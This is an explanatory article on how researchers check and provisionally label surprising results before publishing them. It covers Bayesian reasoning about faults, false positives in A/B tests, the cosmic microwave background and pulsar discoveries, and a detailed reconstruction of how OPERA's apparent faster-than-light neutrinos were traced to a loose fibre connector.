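# Verifying and provisionally labelling surprising experimental results before publication

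## Why are surprising results more often errors than discoveries?

Verifying a surprising result is the work researchers do between getting it and telling others about it. They look for faults in the equipment and the analysis, ask who else should confirm the result, and decide whether to publish it, publish it with a warning, or hold it back. Researchers in every experimental science do some version of this because real exceptions to well-tested theories are rare and faults in experiments are common. A result that contradicts such a theory is therefore, at first, more likely to come from a fault.

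### The basic terms

An *anomaly* is a result that conflicts with well-supported theory or earlier measurements. In the 1990s, for example, physicists at Los Alamos counted many more electron neutrinos in their detector than theory predicted, according to *How not to be fooled in physics*, an article in the particle-physics magazine *Symmetry*.

*Random error* varies from one measurement to the next, and its effect on the average shrinks as data accumulate. If you weigh a coin ten times on a sensitive scale, the last digit will vary, but the average of the ten will be steadier than any single reading. *Systematic error* shifts every measurement the same way, and collecting more data does not reduce it. A scale that reads two grams when empty adds two grams to every weighing. *Sigma* is the standard deviation, the typical size of the random scatter, and researchers use it to say how unlikely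 a result is if only random error is at work. In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, sigma is 50 heads, so 5,150 heads is a three-sigma result, and chance alone produces a count at least that high about once in 700 tries.

A *negative control* is a sample or run that should show no effect, so any effect in it reveals a fault. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* explains the "A/A test", in which companies that test changes to their websites sometimes show two groups of users the same page. If "significant" differences appear much more often than the expected 5% of the time, something in the system is broken. A *positive control* is a known signal that researchers add to show that the method would detect a real one. In 2010 a few members of LIGO, a gravitational-wave observatory, secretly added a fake signal to the data, and hundreds of their colleagues found it and spent six months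 analysing it. *Independent replication* is a repeat by other people whose equipment, materials and code do not share the first team's faults. Joe Weber became briefly famous in 1969 for reporting that he had detected gravitational waves, but other physicists tried to replicate the result and could not.

A team that finds an anomaly can check further, stay silent, or publish under a provisional label, such as "candidate", which warns readers that the result is unconfirmed and may be withdrawn. Checking is slow. Kohavi (2012) reported that several puzzling results from website experiments at Microsoft each took weeks to months of analysis. Publishing early risks spreading a mistake. Staying silent can keep a real discovery from becoming known, and it also prevents outsiders from looking for errors, which is partly why the physicists who seemed to have measured faster-than-light neutrinos in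 2011 went public. The sensible choice depends largely on how likely the anomaly is to be real, and there is a standard way to work that out.

### Weighing the effect against a fault

Bayes' rule is the theorem of probability that governs how much a new piece of evidence should change a belief. In its odds form it reads:

$$\frac{P(\text{effect}\mid\text{result})}{P(\text{no effect}\mid\text{result})} = \frac{P(\text{effect})}{P(\text{no effect})} \times \frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{effect})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{no effect})}$$

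The left side is the odds that the effect is real, given the result. The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, meaning the odds before the experiment. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the result is if the effect is real than if it is not. The denominator of this ratio accounts for faults, since the team can get the result even if there is no effect, either through random error or because something in the experiment mimics the effect.

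Suppose a team sees a signal that would overturn a well-tested theory. Before the experiment such an effect had a 1 in 100,000 chance of existing. The chance that some unnoticed fault would produce the same signal is 1 in 100. If the effect does exist, assume the experiment was certain to show it. The likelihood ratio is then 1 divided by 1/100, or 100, and the odds come to 100 × 1/100,000, which is 1 to 1,000. The effect is about 0.1% likely. Here is how the figure moves as the team does more work:

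| Stage | Chance of getting the result with no effect | Odds for the effect | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First result | 1 in 100 | 1 to 1,000 | about 0.1% |
| After checks for faults | 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 10 | about 9% |
| After an independent experiment | 1 in 10 million | 100 to 1 | about 99% |

In the second row, the team has collected no new data about the effect. It has only checked for faults, for example by swapping cables, rerunning the analysis and trying its controls, until the chance of an undetected fault is 1 in 10,000. The effect is now a hundred times more credible than before, but still probably false. In the third row, another team also sees the signal, in an experiment that had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the same false result.

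The factor of 1,000 applies only if the second experiment is independent of the first. If both teams use the same faulty software, the second experiment will almost certainly repeat the first one's mistake, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the odds stay at about 1 to 10.

The numbers here are invented, and in real cases nobody knows the prior chance of an effect precisely. But the conclusion depends mostly on the ratio between that prior chance and the chance of a fault. A reader who thinks the effect a hundred times more plausible, at 1 in 1,000, starts with about a 9% chance that it is real, rather than 0.1%, and reaches odds of 10 to 1 in favour once the checks are done. So two people can reason well about the same anomaly and still disagree about whether it is ready to publish.

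Sigma hardly matters in this example. Suppose the signal stood six sigma above the background, an excess that random error produces about once in a billion tries. The odds would still be 1,000 to 1 against the effect, because its prior probability is 1 in 100,000 and the chance of a fault producing the result is 1 in 100. Adding the one-in-a-billion chance of a fluke makes no visible difference. Someone who ignored faults would compare the prior with the chance of a fluke alone and get odds of 10,000 to 1 in favour. A three-sigma result would be nearly as good as a six-sigma one, since it raises the total chance of getting the result without the effect only from 1% to about 1.1%. A high sigma matters only once checks have made faults rare. If the chance of a fault fell to 1 in 10,000, a three-sigma result would be much weaker evidence than a six-sigma one, because a fluke of that size would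 be more likely than a fault.

Particle physicists conventionally demand five sigma before they claim a discovery. *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013) says that the real question becomes "new physics or an uncontrolled systematic effect?" at about three sigma, as long as the analysis allows for the number of places where a fluke could have appeared. The five-sigma rule arose partly because physicists who look through thousands of graphs will find plenty of three-sigma bumps by chance. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) gives a second likely motive. Many spurious particles of the past came from mistakes in modelling the detector, and a high threshold gives "crude protection" against those mistakes.

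A threshold set in sigma is crude because each team has to estimate its own sigma. *Statistical Issues in Searches for New Physics* (2014) points out that if systematic errors make up most of the uncertainty and a team puts them at half their true size, an apparent six-sigma discovery is really a three-sigma one. There is good evidence that researchers badly misjudge their errors. In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, physics and other fields, and found that measurements of the same quantity disagreed by five sigma up to 100,000 times more often than a normal distribution predicts, which random error cannot explain.

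In 1954, Soal and Bateman reported a telepathy experiment in which a Mrs Gloria Stewart guessed cards 37,100 times, with a one in five chance of being right each time. Chance predicts 7,420 correct guesses, with a standard deviation of 77. Stewart got 9,410, which is 25.8 standard deviations too many. The physicist E. T. Jaynes, in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of the textbook *Probability Theory* (2003), agreed that luck could not explain the score but still did not believe in the telepathy. Someone might have made mistakes in the records or left out the bad days, or Stewart might have had a small mirror that the experimenters missed. Any of these would produce the score about as easily as telepathy would, and Jaynes thought each of them likelier than telepathy to begin with. The score therefore rules out chance but barely changes how likely telepathy is compared with error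 or trickery. A more extreme score would only make a sceptical reader more confident that error or trickery was the explanation.

### Ordinary studies and Twyman's law

Most research does not try to overturn physics, and the ideas under test have a much better chance than 1 in 100,000. A large share of positive results can be wrong all the same, even with no faults anywhere. Take 1,000 ideas of which 10%, or 100, are true. The studies have 80% power, meaning that they detect a true effect 80% of the time, so they find 80 of the 100. They use the usual 5% threshold, so 5% of the 900 false ideas pass by luck, which is another 45. Out of 125 positive results, 45 are false:

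$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.05} = 0.36$$

*P-values* (2016) gives the general formula and the same 36%. The threshold is the chance of a positive result if the idea is false, but people tend to expect 5% because they read it as the chance that a positive result is wrong. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) reports this misreading in textbooks and in the documentation of companies that sell testing software.

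The share of positive results that are false depends heavily on how many of the tested ideas are true, and "surprising" more or less means that few of them are. If only 1% of the ideas are true and everything else is unchanged, 86% of the positive results are false.

The 36% is calculated from assumptions, not measured. Kohavi and colleagues collected estimates of how often ideas succeed at companies that run many experiments, from about a third at Microsoft down to 8% for Airbnb's search. They count only improvements as successes, which halves the threshold to 2.5%, and at a 10% success rate they calculate that 22% of significant improvements are false positives. In medicine, Jager and Leek extracted 5,322 p-values from journal abstracts and estimated that about 14% of the significant results were false. *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals*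 (2023) contrasts this estimate with the claim that most published research is wrong. The 14% is lower than the 36% partly because many studies have p-values far below the 5% threshold. Psychology looks worse. When the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies in 2015, only a little over a third gave a significant result again, although some of the failures may be true effects that the repeat missed.

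These figures cover only random error. Results can also be wrong because of faults, which probably matter more when the result is extreme. Twyman's law, named after Tony Twyman, a market researcher who measured television audiences, says that any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong. If the number of users on a website doubles overnight, the first thing to suspect is the software that counts them. The law applies Bayes' rule informally. Counting errors that double a figure are uncommon, but real overnight doublings are rarer, so an error is the more likely explanation.

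Kohavi has seen tens of thousands of online experiments at Microsoft, Amazon and Airbnb. In a typical one, half the visitors to a site see a new design and half see the old one, and the company compares how many in each group click or buy. Kohavi (2023), in *When Not to Trust a Published A/B Test*, recalls invoking Twyman's law many times when colleagues presented extreme results, and says that "probably 9 out of 10 times" they then found a problem that invalidated the result. This figure is a recollection rather than a count, and the rate in a physics laboratory could be quite different. But it fits Kohavi's claim that real improvements of more than 10% in an important measure are extremely rare.

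In one test that Kohavi and colleagues examined, a new web page supposedly raised the rate at which visitors became customers by 337%. On the old page, 3 of 82 visitors became customers, compared with 12 of 75 on the new one. The test was so small that it had about a 3% chance of detecting a 10% improvement, which would already be large. Kohavi and colleagues put the chance that the result was false at 63%, on the generous assumption that a third of all ideas work.

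In 2023 a marketing journal reported that rounding the corners of buttons and other elements on a web page raised clicks by 55%, based on 919 visits. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, ran three replications with about two million users or more in each. Clicks rose by 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, and none of these increases differed significantly from zero. This can happen without anyone making a mistake, because in a very small study only a wildly exaggerated estimate can pass the significance threshold.

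In the same article's second study, on advertisements, the problem was a fault. The design called for an even split between two kinds of advertisement, but one appeared 65,495 times and the other 83,331 times, a 46-sigma departure. Google's advertising system had been choosing which people saw which advertisement, so the two audiences differed from the start, and nobody could tell what effect the rounded corners had. Here the huge sigma is useful because it points to the fault. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, caught a bug in a similar test of rounded corners on its donation box. The test showed a 15% drop, which the staff thought implausibly large, so they asked an outside statistician, who noticed that the two groups were unbalanced. The bug turned out to be the cause.

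### Hume, Sagan and the risk of too much doubt

Philosophers used this reasoning long before software companies did. David Hume argued in 1748 that testimony cannot establish a miracle unless its falsehood would be even more miraculous than the event. The comparison in the worked example, 1 in 100,000 against 1 in 100, is the same, with a fault in place of false testimony. Some decades later, Pierre-Simon Laplace added that people who report miracles often weaken the belief they want to inspire, because their stories make it so likely that they are mistaken or lying.

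The astronomer Carl Sagan said that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence", and physicists who write about statistics take this quite literally. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) gives the example of an experiment that seems to show that energy is not conserved. The prior odds against this are so long that only an enormous likelihood ratio could make the claim believable or publishable. For the same reason, *Statistical Issues in Searches for New Physics* suggests requiring more sigmas for a claim about a new type of neutrino than for one about a process that theory already predicts.

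One objection to requiring extraordinary evidence for extraordinary claims is that the people who decide which claims are extraordinary already believe the accepted theory. They can always imagine one more fault that nobody has looked for. If that is enough to dismiss a result, no result can ever count against the theory.

People have sometimes rejected surprising claims that were true. In Laplace's youth, educated people dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky as ignorant folklore. They changed their minds only after meteorites fell at L'Aigle in France in 1803 and left fragments that scientists could study. Jaynes met a milder form of disbelief when he and a student, G. L. Bretthorst, found a way of analysing signals that improved on the standard method by orders of magnitude. Other researchers at first did not believe it. Jaynes thought a 50% improvement would have convinced them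 at once.

However, Bayes' rule does not justify dismissing a surprising result, because a suspected fault is also a claim about the world that people can test. Each time a test fails to find the fault, its probability must fall, and a sceptic who refuses to lower it is no longer following the rule. The same is true of anyone who gives the new effect a prior probability of exactly zero, since no evidence can then change it. Jaynes and Bretthorst won people over by giving away their computer programs, so that doubters could try the method on their own data. Testing also worked in two famous cases from radio astronomy, where nobody was looking for the discovery and the people who made it were themselves convinced that something was broken.

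### Two anomalies that survived

In 1964 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson were preparing a horn-shaped antenna at Bell Laboratories in New Jersey to measure faint radio waves from the outskirts of the Milky Way. They planned to check the equipment first with a negative control, a measurement at a wavelength of about 7 centimetres, where they expected to detect nothing from that source. Radio astronomers express the strength of noise as a temperature, and the antenna should have registered about 3.3 kelvin from the atmosphere, the ground and its own walls. The control failed because the first recording showed about 7.5 kelvin.

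*The Cosmic Microwave Background Radiation*, Wilson's Nobel lecture (1978), describes the possible causes of the excess noise that he and Penzias checked. The comparison source, which they cooled with liquid helium, could not be colder than 4.2 kelvin, and the antenna was at least 2 kelvin hotter than that, so an error in the source could not explain the excess. The atmosphere was not noisier than they had thought, because its contribution changed by the expected amount as they tilted the antenna towards the horizon. They found no sign of man-made interference when they pointed the antenna at New York City. The Milky Way was far too weak at that wavelength, and its signal would have varied across the sky. A pair of pigeons living in the horn had coated part of it with droppings, but removing the birds and cleaning the horn reduced the excess only slightly. Putting aluminium tape over the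 riveted joints also had little effect. Over the almost one year that had passed, a source in the solar system would have shifted its position and radiation from a high-altitude nuclear explosion in 1962 would have faded, so they ruled out both.

They still had not explained the noise, and might have kept looking for a fault. Then Penzias mentioned it to a colleague who had heard of theoretical work by P. J. E. Peebles, in Robert Dicke's group at Princeton. Peebles had calculated that a hot early universe would have left faint radiation in every direction. In terms of Bayes' rule, the year of checks had lowered the probability of a fault, and Peebles's work now raised the prior probability of a real effect.

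The two groups published letters side by side in 1965. Penzias and Wilson reported an unexplained excess of 3.5 kelvin, with an uncertainty of 1 kelvin, and referred readers to the companion letter by Dicke, Peebles and colleagues (1965) for a possible explanation. Because they were worried about systematic errors, their uncertainty was the sum of the largest errors they thought possible from each source, rather than a standard deviation. They deliberately left the cosmology out of their letter, partly because they thought the measurement might remain valid even if the theory did not. By December a Princeton team had measured 3.0 kelvin at a different wavelength, and a British team soon measured 2.8 kelvin. Astronomers also realised that observations of interstellar molecules from some thirty years before had already provided a measure of the radiation's temperature. Cosmologists now treat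 the radiation as a relic of the early universe.

This story partly supports the objectors. In 1961 an engineer, E. A. Ohm, had reported that the receiving system on the same antenna ran 3.3 kelvin hotter than its parts could account for. The excess was smaller than the experimental errors, so nobody paid it much attention. The reason seems to have been imprecise equipment more than loyalty to a theory, but a real signal still went unrecognised for about four years after it was published. People also tend to remember the anomalies that survived suspicion, and there is no list of those that researchers wrongly discarded.

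The first pulsar took months to confirm. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell, a doctoral student at Cambridge, was reading nearly 100 feet of paper chart a day from a new radio telescope. She noticed an occasional bit of "scruff" that didn't look like a known kind of source or quite like interference. Bell Burnell (1979) recalls in *Little Green Men, White Dwarfs or Pulsars?* that a faster recording at the end of November showed regular pulses 1⅓ seconds apart. Her supervisor, Antony Hewish, immediately took them for man-made, because no known star could pulse that fast.

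But old recordings showed that the source appeared about four minutes earlier each day, as stars do. Human activity on Earth does not follow this sidereal schedule, except, as Bell Burnell noted, that of astronomers. The group considered and ruled out radar bouncing off the Moon, satellites in odd orbits and a large corrugated metal building next to the telescope. Two colleagues detected the pulses with another telescope that had its own receivers, which ruled out an instrument fault. Another colleague measured how much the longer radio waves lagged behind the shorter ones on their way through space, which placed the source far outside the solar system but inside the galaxy.

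That left the possibility that the signal came from another civilisation. Bell had been marking odd signals on the charts with a question mark or, as a joke, "LGM" for Little Green Men, she later told the University of Cambridge. Nobody in the group really believed the signal came from aliens, but they could not rule it out. Just before Christmas the senior members met to discuss how to announce such a result responsibly and whom to tell first, but they did not reach a decision. Hewish looked for the small regular changes in timing that a planet's orbit would cause and found only those caused by the Earth's. On the evening of the meeting, Bell found a similar signal in a completely different part of the sky, and it too proved to be a series of pulses, 1.2 seconds apart. It was very unlikely that two separate civilisations were signalling to the Earth at the same time on the same improbable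 frequency. Two more sources followed in January.

The group sent its paper to *Nature* at the end of January, based on only three hours of observing the source. Some people later complained that the group had kept the discovery secret too long, which Bell Burnell thought unfair. According to Astronomy's *Feb. 24, 1968* (2026), the paper came out on 24 February 1968 and offered a "tentative explanation" that the pulses might come from the swelling and shrinking of white dwarfs or neutron stars, two kinds of very dense dead star. The pulses were real, but the explanation was only half right, since pulsars are neutron stars that pulse because they spin.

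## How do researchers find faults in equipment and analysis?

Penzias and Wilson's long list of possible causes was not unusual. A result depends on the theory under test and on every cable, clock and line of code between the event and the final number, and nobody can tell from a strange result alone which of these is at fault. Philosophers call this Duhem's problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem. Error Statistics' *Philosophy of Scientific Experiment* (2023) describes how scientists deal with it by running small local tests that separate the possible sources of an effect.

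### The sequence of checks

Researchers usually begin with the cheapest checks and move towards those that need more time or outside help. The order varies between fields, but a typical sequence is:

1. Repeat the run. If the anomaly disappears, it was probably a fluke or a passing disturbance. A steady fault will still be there.
2. Recalibrate every link in the measuring chain. This means measuring each delay, gain or offset again and comparing it with the value that the analysis assumes, including for parts that nobody suspects.
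3. Swap one component at a time. If a team changes a cable and a sensor together and the anomaly goes away, it won't know which of them was at fault.
4. Inject a known signal, as a positive control. This tests only the parts that the signal passes through.
5. Compare the result with one from another instrument, preferably one that shares as little equipment as possible with the first.
6. Work out what the suspected fault would have done. If it caused the anomaly, it should account for the size, the direction and the starting date, and repairing it should make the anomaly go away.

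Finding a fault, such as a bad connector, does not by itself explain a surprising result, because any large apparatus contains faults and most are harmless. The team still has to show that the fault caused the result, and this last step is easy to skip.

Allan Franklin, a physicist turned philosopher of science, drew up a more general list of strategies in the 1980s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* introduces it with an argument from the philosopher Ian Hacking. If two completely different kinds of instrument show the same pattern of dots, it would be a preposterous coincidence for both to have produced it in error, because their backgrounds and systematic errors differ. When only one kind of instrument exists, researchers need other arguments. Franklin's first is calibration, in which the apparatus has to reproduce something already known. A new spectrometer,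 for example, should give the familiar spectrum of hydrogen.

Franklin also lists reproducing artefacts that should be present, eliminating plausible errors and rival explanations, relying on a well-supported theory of the apparatus or of the phenomenon, and using statistical arguments. Sometimes the results themselves are evidence that the instrument works. Galileo's crude telescope might have produced false specks of light near Jupiter, but it's hard to see how it could have produced specks that moved and disappeared like orbiting moons.

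None of these strategies guarantees a correct result. The physicists who seemed to have measured faster-than-light neutrinos in 2011 used most of them and were still wrong.

### How OPERA timed neutrinos

OPERA was a detector deep under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. Physicists built it to study how neutrinos, which have almost no mass and rarely interact with anything, change from one type into another. The neutrinos came through the Earth's crust from CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, about 730 kilometres away. Because OPERA recorded when they arrived, the team could also calculate their speed.

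Light would cover the distance between the two laboratories in about 2.4 milliseconds, and the team wanted to time the neutrinos to within about ten nanoseconds (billionths of a second). *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) describes their method. Surveyors measured the distance to within 20 centimetres, which light crosses in less than a nanosecond. Both laboratories installed the same model of GPS receiver and caesium atomic clock. The Swiss national metrology institute calibrated the two systems, and its German counterpart independently checked the link between them with a portable device.

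GPS signals do not reach underground, so the time signal had to travel from a receiver on the surface through 8.3 kilometres of optical fibre to OPERA's master clock, and then to the detector's electronics. Each stage added a delay that the analysis had to allow for. The fibre link alone added about 41,000 nanoseconds, nearly 700 times the anomaly the team later reported.

The team measured this delay with a two-way method that avoids the need for synchronised clocks at both ends. They sent a pulse down the normal route, A, and another down a spare fibre, B, and recorded the difference between the arrival times at the bottom. Then they sent a pulse down A and back up B and recorded the total time at the top. Adding the two readings and halving the sum gives the delay along A:

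$$t_A = \frac{(t_A - t_B) + (t_A + t_B)}{2}$$

They also carried a caesium clock between the two places and got the same delay. These calibrations dated from 2006 and 2007.

The departure times were harder to measure. CERN made the neutrinos by firing protons at a graphite target in pulses 10,500 nanoseconds long, and any proton in a pulse could have produced the neutrino that OPERA detected. The team recorded the shape of each pulse and added together those of the pulses that led to detections. They then shifted the combined shape in time until it best fitted the arrival times of about 16,000 neutrinos. Because the pulses had sharp edges and dips, the fit was precise to about 7 nanoseconds.

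While they worked on the fit, the team deliberately used outdated calibration values from 2006 so that nobody could see the true answer and steer towards it. With those values, the neutrinos appeared to arrive 1,048.5 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. The final calibrations cut this apparent lead by 987.8 nanoseconds to 60.7 nanoseconds, or about 18 metres.

The statistical uncertainty was 6.9 nanoseconds, and the team estimated the systematic uncertainty at 7.4 nanoseconds. The combined uncertainty, the square root of the sum of their squares, was about 10.1 nanoseconds, so the result was 6.0 sigma from zero.

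### What the early checks could detect

The team had looked for faults before announcing the result. They compared daytime neutrino arrivals with nighttime ones, and summer arrivals with those in spring and autumn, and found no meaningful difference. They also simulated 100 experiments with a false time shift built in, and the analysis recovered the shift to within 0.3 nanoseconds.

A monitor at CERN recorded the protons as they passed. The team measured the monitor's delay by injecting an electrical pulse, which gave 581 ± 10 nanoseconds. They worried that the pulse might not behave like real protons, so they checked the result by timing bunches of protons with two faster detectors further up the beam line, and got 580 ± 5 nanoseconds.

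These checks were sensible, but none could have exposed a constant fault in the fibre link. The simulations tested only the software, and splitting the data by time of day or season reveals a fault only if it varies between those times.

Evidence from outside the experiment gave strong reasons for doubt. Cartwright (2024), in *Superluminal neutrinos*, recalls that neutrinos from the supernova of 1987, 156,000 light years away, reached the Earth about three hours before astronomers saw its light. At the speed OPERA reported, they would have arrived nearly four years before the light. The supernova neutrinos had much less energy than OPERA's, so the two measurements could both be right if speed rose steeply with energy, but OPERA found no such difference between its own high-energy and low-energy neutrinos. The American experiment MINOS gave OPERA's result weak support, as it had earlier measured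 a speed above that of light, though only by 1.8 sigma.

The theorists Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow soon added the objection that neutrinos moving faster than light should lose energy by producing pairs of electrons and positrons along the way. ICARUS, another detector at Gran Sasso in the same beam, looked for such pairs and found none.

### The decision to announce

Antonio Ereditato, who led OPERA, said in Nautilus' *The Data That Threatened to Break Physics* that the team had checked and rechecked the measurement from spring until the announcement on 23 September 2011. Some checks had to wait because the CERN beam could not be stopped for them. Meanwhile, the result had leaked, and rumours of a violation of relativity were spreading. Ereditato thought that refusing to comment would look like hiding something from the taxpayers who funded the work. The collaboration voted by a large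 majority to go public.

The team presented the result at a CERN seminar and posted a full technical paper. They called it an "anomaly", avoided words such as "discovery", and declined to interpret it theoretically. At the seminar, Ereditato asked other physicists to find the mistake or redo the measurement.

The paper and the talk both included the caveat, but the researchers could not control whether headlines kept it. Some newspapers were cautious, such as the *New York Times*, which wrote that neutrinos "may have" broken the speed limit. But the *Daily Telegraph* reported that CERN scientists had broken the speed of light, and *Scientific American* reported that particles had been found to travel faster than light.

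According to The MIT Press Reader's *The OPERA Experiment and the Value of High-Profile Scientific Blunders*, more than 40 articles cited the OPERA paper within a week, and about 180 had by the end of the year. Some proposed new physics, and others looked for errors in the analysis. The physicist John Learned correctly guessed that any mistake would be in details outsiders could not see.

### A repeat that shared the fault

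The statistical fit was the most obvious possible source of error, because it depended on matching thousands of neutrinos to long pulses. From 22 October to 6 November, CERN instead sent bunches about 3 nanoseconds long and 524 nanoseconds apart, so that the team could match each neutrino to its own bunch. This weaker beam gave only 20 usable neutrinos, which arrived 62.1 nanoseconds early on average, with a statistical uncertainty of 3.7 nanoseconds.

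The repeat ruled out the fit as the cause, and to many people it looked like confirmation. Ereditato remembers being frightened because the critics seemed to have run out of arguments. But the repeat had used the same fibre and master clock, so a fault in either would have made the new run wrong too.

The team did not remeasure the timing link until 6–8 December, according to *OPERA*, a physicist's reconstruction of the affair (Strassler, 2012). The delay from the surface to the master clock had grown from 40,995.5 nanoseconds in 2006 to 41,068.6, an increase of about 73 nanoseconds. The team traced the change to the connector at the end of the fibre, which was not screwed all the way into the box that turned light into an electrical signal. When they tightened it, the delay fell to 40,994.1 nanoseconds, and the jitter in the signal, which had roughly doubled, returned to its old value.

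A bad optical connection normally weakens a signal, and it was not obvious why it would also delay one. Incoming light built up a voltage over about 100 nanoseconds, and the master clock responded when the voltage reached 5 volts. With the connector partly out, less light got in, so the voltage took longer to reach that level and the clock responded late.

The analysis still allowed only about 40,996 nanoseconds for the signal's journey. OPERA's underground clock was therefore about 73 nanoseconds behind, so every neutrino's time-stamp was too early by that amount. The team's table of systematic uncertainties lists 1 nanosecond for the fibres at Gran Sasso. That was a fair estimate of the uncertainty in a measurement of the link made years before, but it did not cover any later change in the link.

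A second fault had the opposite effect, making neutrinos seem late. The master clock gained 124 nanoseconds per second between corrections, so the error grew from zero to about 74 nanoseconds over each 0.6-second cycle of data-taking. For events spread evenly through the cycle, the average error would have been 37 nanoseconds, enough to cancel half the effect of the fibre.

However, the neutrinos tended to arrive early in the cycle in the main run and very early in the short-pulse run, so the fibre fault dominated in both. Strassler calls this an unlucky accident. If the neutrinos had been spread evenly across the cycle, the main run would have shown perhaps half the anomaly of the short-pulse run, and the team would have known in November that something was wrong. The team would also have noticed if the connector had slipped halfway through the main run, because the measured travel times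 would have differed before and after the slip.

### ICARUS and the cosmic-ray muons

ICARUS had timed neutrinos from the same short pulses. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (Antonello, Aprili and colleagues, March 2012) reported seven of them. On average they arrived 0.3 nanoseconds before light would have, with a statistical uncertainty of 4.9 nanoseconds and a systematic uncertainty of 9.0. Even with only seven neutrinos, a 60-nanosecond effect would have been nearly six times the combined uncertainty.

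ICARUS was only partly independent of OPERA. Both used the same beam, the same proton monitor, the same GPS link between the laboratories and much of the same distance survey. But ICARUS had its own detector electronics and a separate link from the surface, which its team calibrated in December 2011. This made the disagreement between the two more useful for finding the fault than a result from a completely separate experiment would have been. An error in the shared equipment should have affected both detectors, so the fault had to be in something only OPERA used. By then the OPERA team had already found the connector.

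The researchers did not know how long the connector had been loose. A photograph taken for another reason in October 2011 showed it in the same position as in December. That was enough to discredit the short-pulse run. The main run went back to 2009, however, and nobody could find an earlier photograph to show whether the connector had been loose throughout it.

The answer came from cosmic-ray muons, which had nothing to do with CERN. Muons are heavier relatives of the electron, produced when cosmic rays strike the atmosphere. The Large Volume Detector, which is designed to detect neutrinos from exploding stars, stood about 160 metres from OPERA. Rock usually stops muons travelling horizontally, but the mountain is thinner in the direction of the town of Teramo, and about one muon every four days crossed both detectors. In *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up*, Agafonova, Antonioli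 and colleagues (2012) collected 306 of these muons from 2007 to early 2012 and compared the two time-stamps for each.

Muons always take the same time to cross the 160 metres between LVD and OPERA, so the difference between the two time stamps should change only if one of the clocks changes. The difference averaged about 580 nanoseconds in late 2007, was close to 670 from September 2008 to the end of 2011, and dropped to about 570 after the repair. LVD's three internal clocks had stayed synchronised with one another, so the change was in OPERA. Agafonova and colleagues put the shift at 73 nanoseconds, with an uncertainty of 9, which matches the fibre measurement.

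The 2012 average is based on only nine muons. The 23 muons from May to August 2008 averaged 628 nanoseconds, between the two levels, so the data date the slip only to about the middle of 2008. But OPERA's neutrino timing data began in 2009, and by then the higher value was well established.

The muon data also confirmed the clock drift. When the team sorted the muons by their position in the 0.6-second cycle, the timing error grew by 114 ± 14 nanoseconds per second, compared with the 124 they had measured directly.

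The team could now calculate how early neutrinos travelling at the speed of light would have seemed to arrive because of the two faults. The results roughly matched the early arrivals measured in both runs, so the faults accounted for the anomaly. The table starts from 57.8 nanoseconds for the main run because a revised analysis in November 2011 had lowered the original figure of 60.7.

| Measurement | Before correction | After correction |
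|---|---|---|
| OPERA, long pulses | 57.8 ns early | 6.5 ns early |
| OPERA, short pulses | 62.1 ns early | 1.9 ns late |
| ICARUS, short pulses in 2011 | 0.3 ns early | not needed |

The remaining 6.5 nanoseconds are less than the statistical uncertainty alone, which is 7.4 nanoseconds. ICARUS repeated its measurement with a new bunched beam in May 2012. *Precision measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (2012) reports a difference of 0.10 nanoseconds from light's travel time, based on 25 neutrinos, with uncertainties of 0.67 and 2.39 nanoseconds.

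### Should the team have found it sooner?

News of the bad connector became public in late February 2012, and the collaboration held a vote of confidence in its leaders the following month. Member institutions each had one vote, and they decided 16 to 13 against the leaders. This was short of the two-thirds majority needed to remove them, but Ereditato and the physics coordinator, Dario Autiero, both resigned.

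Strassler praises the detective work but is much more critical of what came before it. Strassler thinks anyone who may have made a radical discovery should list every part of the apparatus that could affect the measurement and check each in more than one way. Nobody had checked the timing link by this method since 2007. Strassler was also puzzled that the team had not compared muons with LVD before going public, since the data already existed. Physics Today's *Skepticism versus open-mindedness* (2012) likewise concluded that OPERA seemed to have posted its result before thoroughly checking its equipment.

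Cartwright thinks this is rather unfair. The team had no reason to suspect the connector, and even someone who did suspect it would have expected it to weaken the signal, not delay it. The announcement was careful and came with a full technical paper. Keeping such a result quiet for long would have been very difficult, because particle physicists gossip. Cartwright concludes that the best option was probably a public statement stressing how preliminary the result was.

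Cartwright and Strassler are partly answering different questions, and Strassler has the better case on the checking. Cartwright explains convincingly why nobody guessed the mechanism, but a team can remeasure a delay without guessing what might have changed it. When OPERA remeasured the link's delay, the discrepancy appeared almost at once. The link also contributed the largest single delay at the Gran Sasso end, and a change of less than 0.2% in that delay was enough to produce the whole anomaly.

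Cartwright's case about the announcement is stronger. Going public led to a redesigned beam within a month and a measurement by a rival detector. But as far as Cartwright knows, nobody outside the team identified the exact fault in advance, despite all the papers people wrote. Only the people with access to the equipment could check it connector by connector.

### The experimenters' regress

OPERA's physicists kept searching because they found the result hard to believe. The sociologist Harry Collins has argued that judging an experiment by its result can be circular. He began fieldwork among gravitational-wave physicists in 1972, while they were arguing about Joe Weber's claim to have detected the waves. A good detector registers gravitational waves when they are present and nothing when they are not, but the physicists disagreed about whether they were present. When another group's detector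 found nothing, the group could say that Weber was wrong, and Weber could say that their detector was no good.

Collins called this the experimenters' regress. Collins (2016), in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, traces the idea to a 1975 paper about the limits of what replication alone can settle. In Collins's account, something other than the experiments has to end the regress, such as growing agreement among physicists about whose work to trust.

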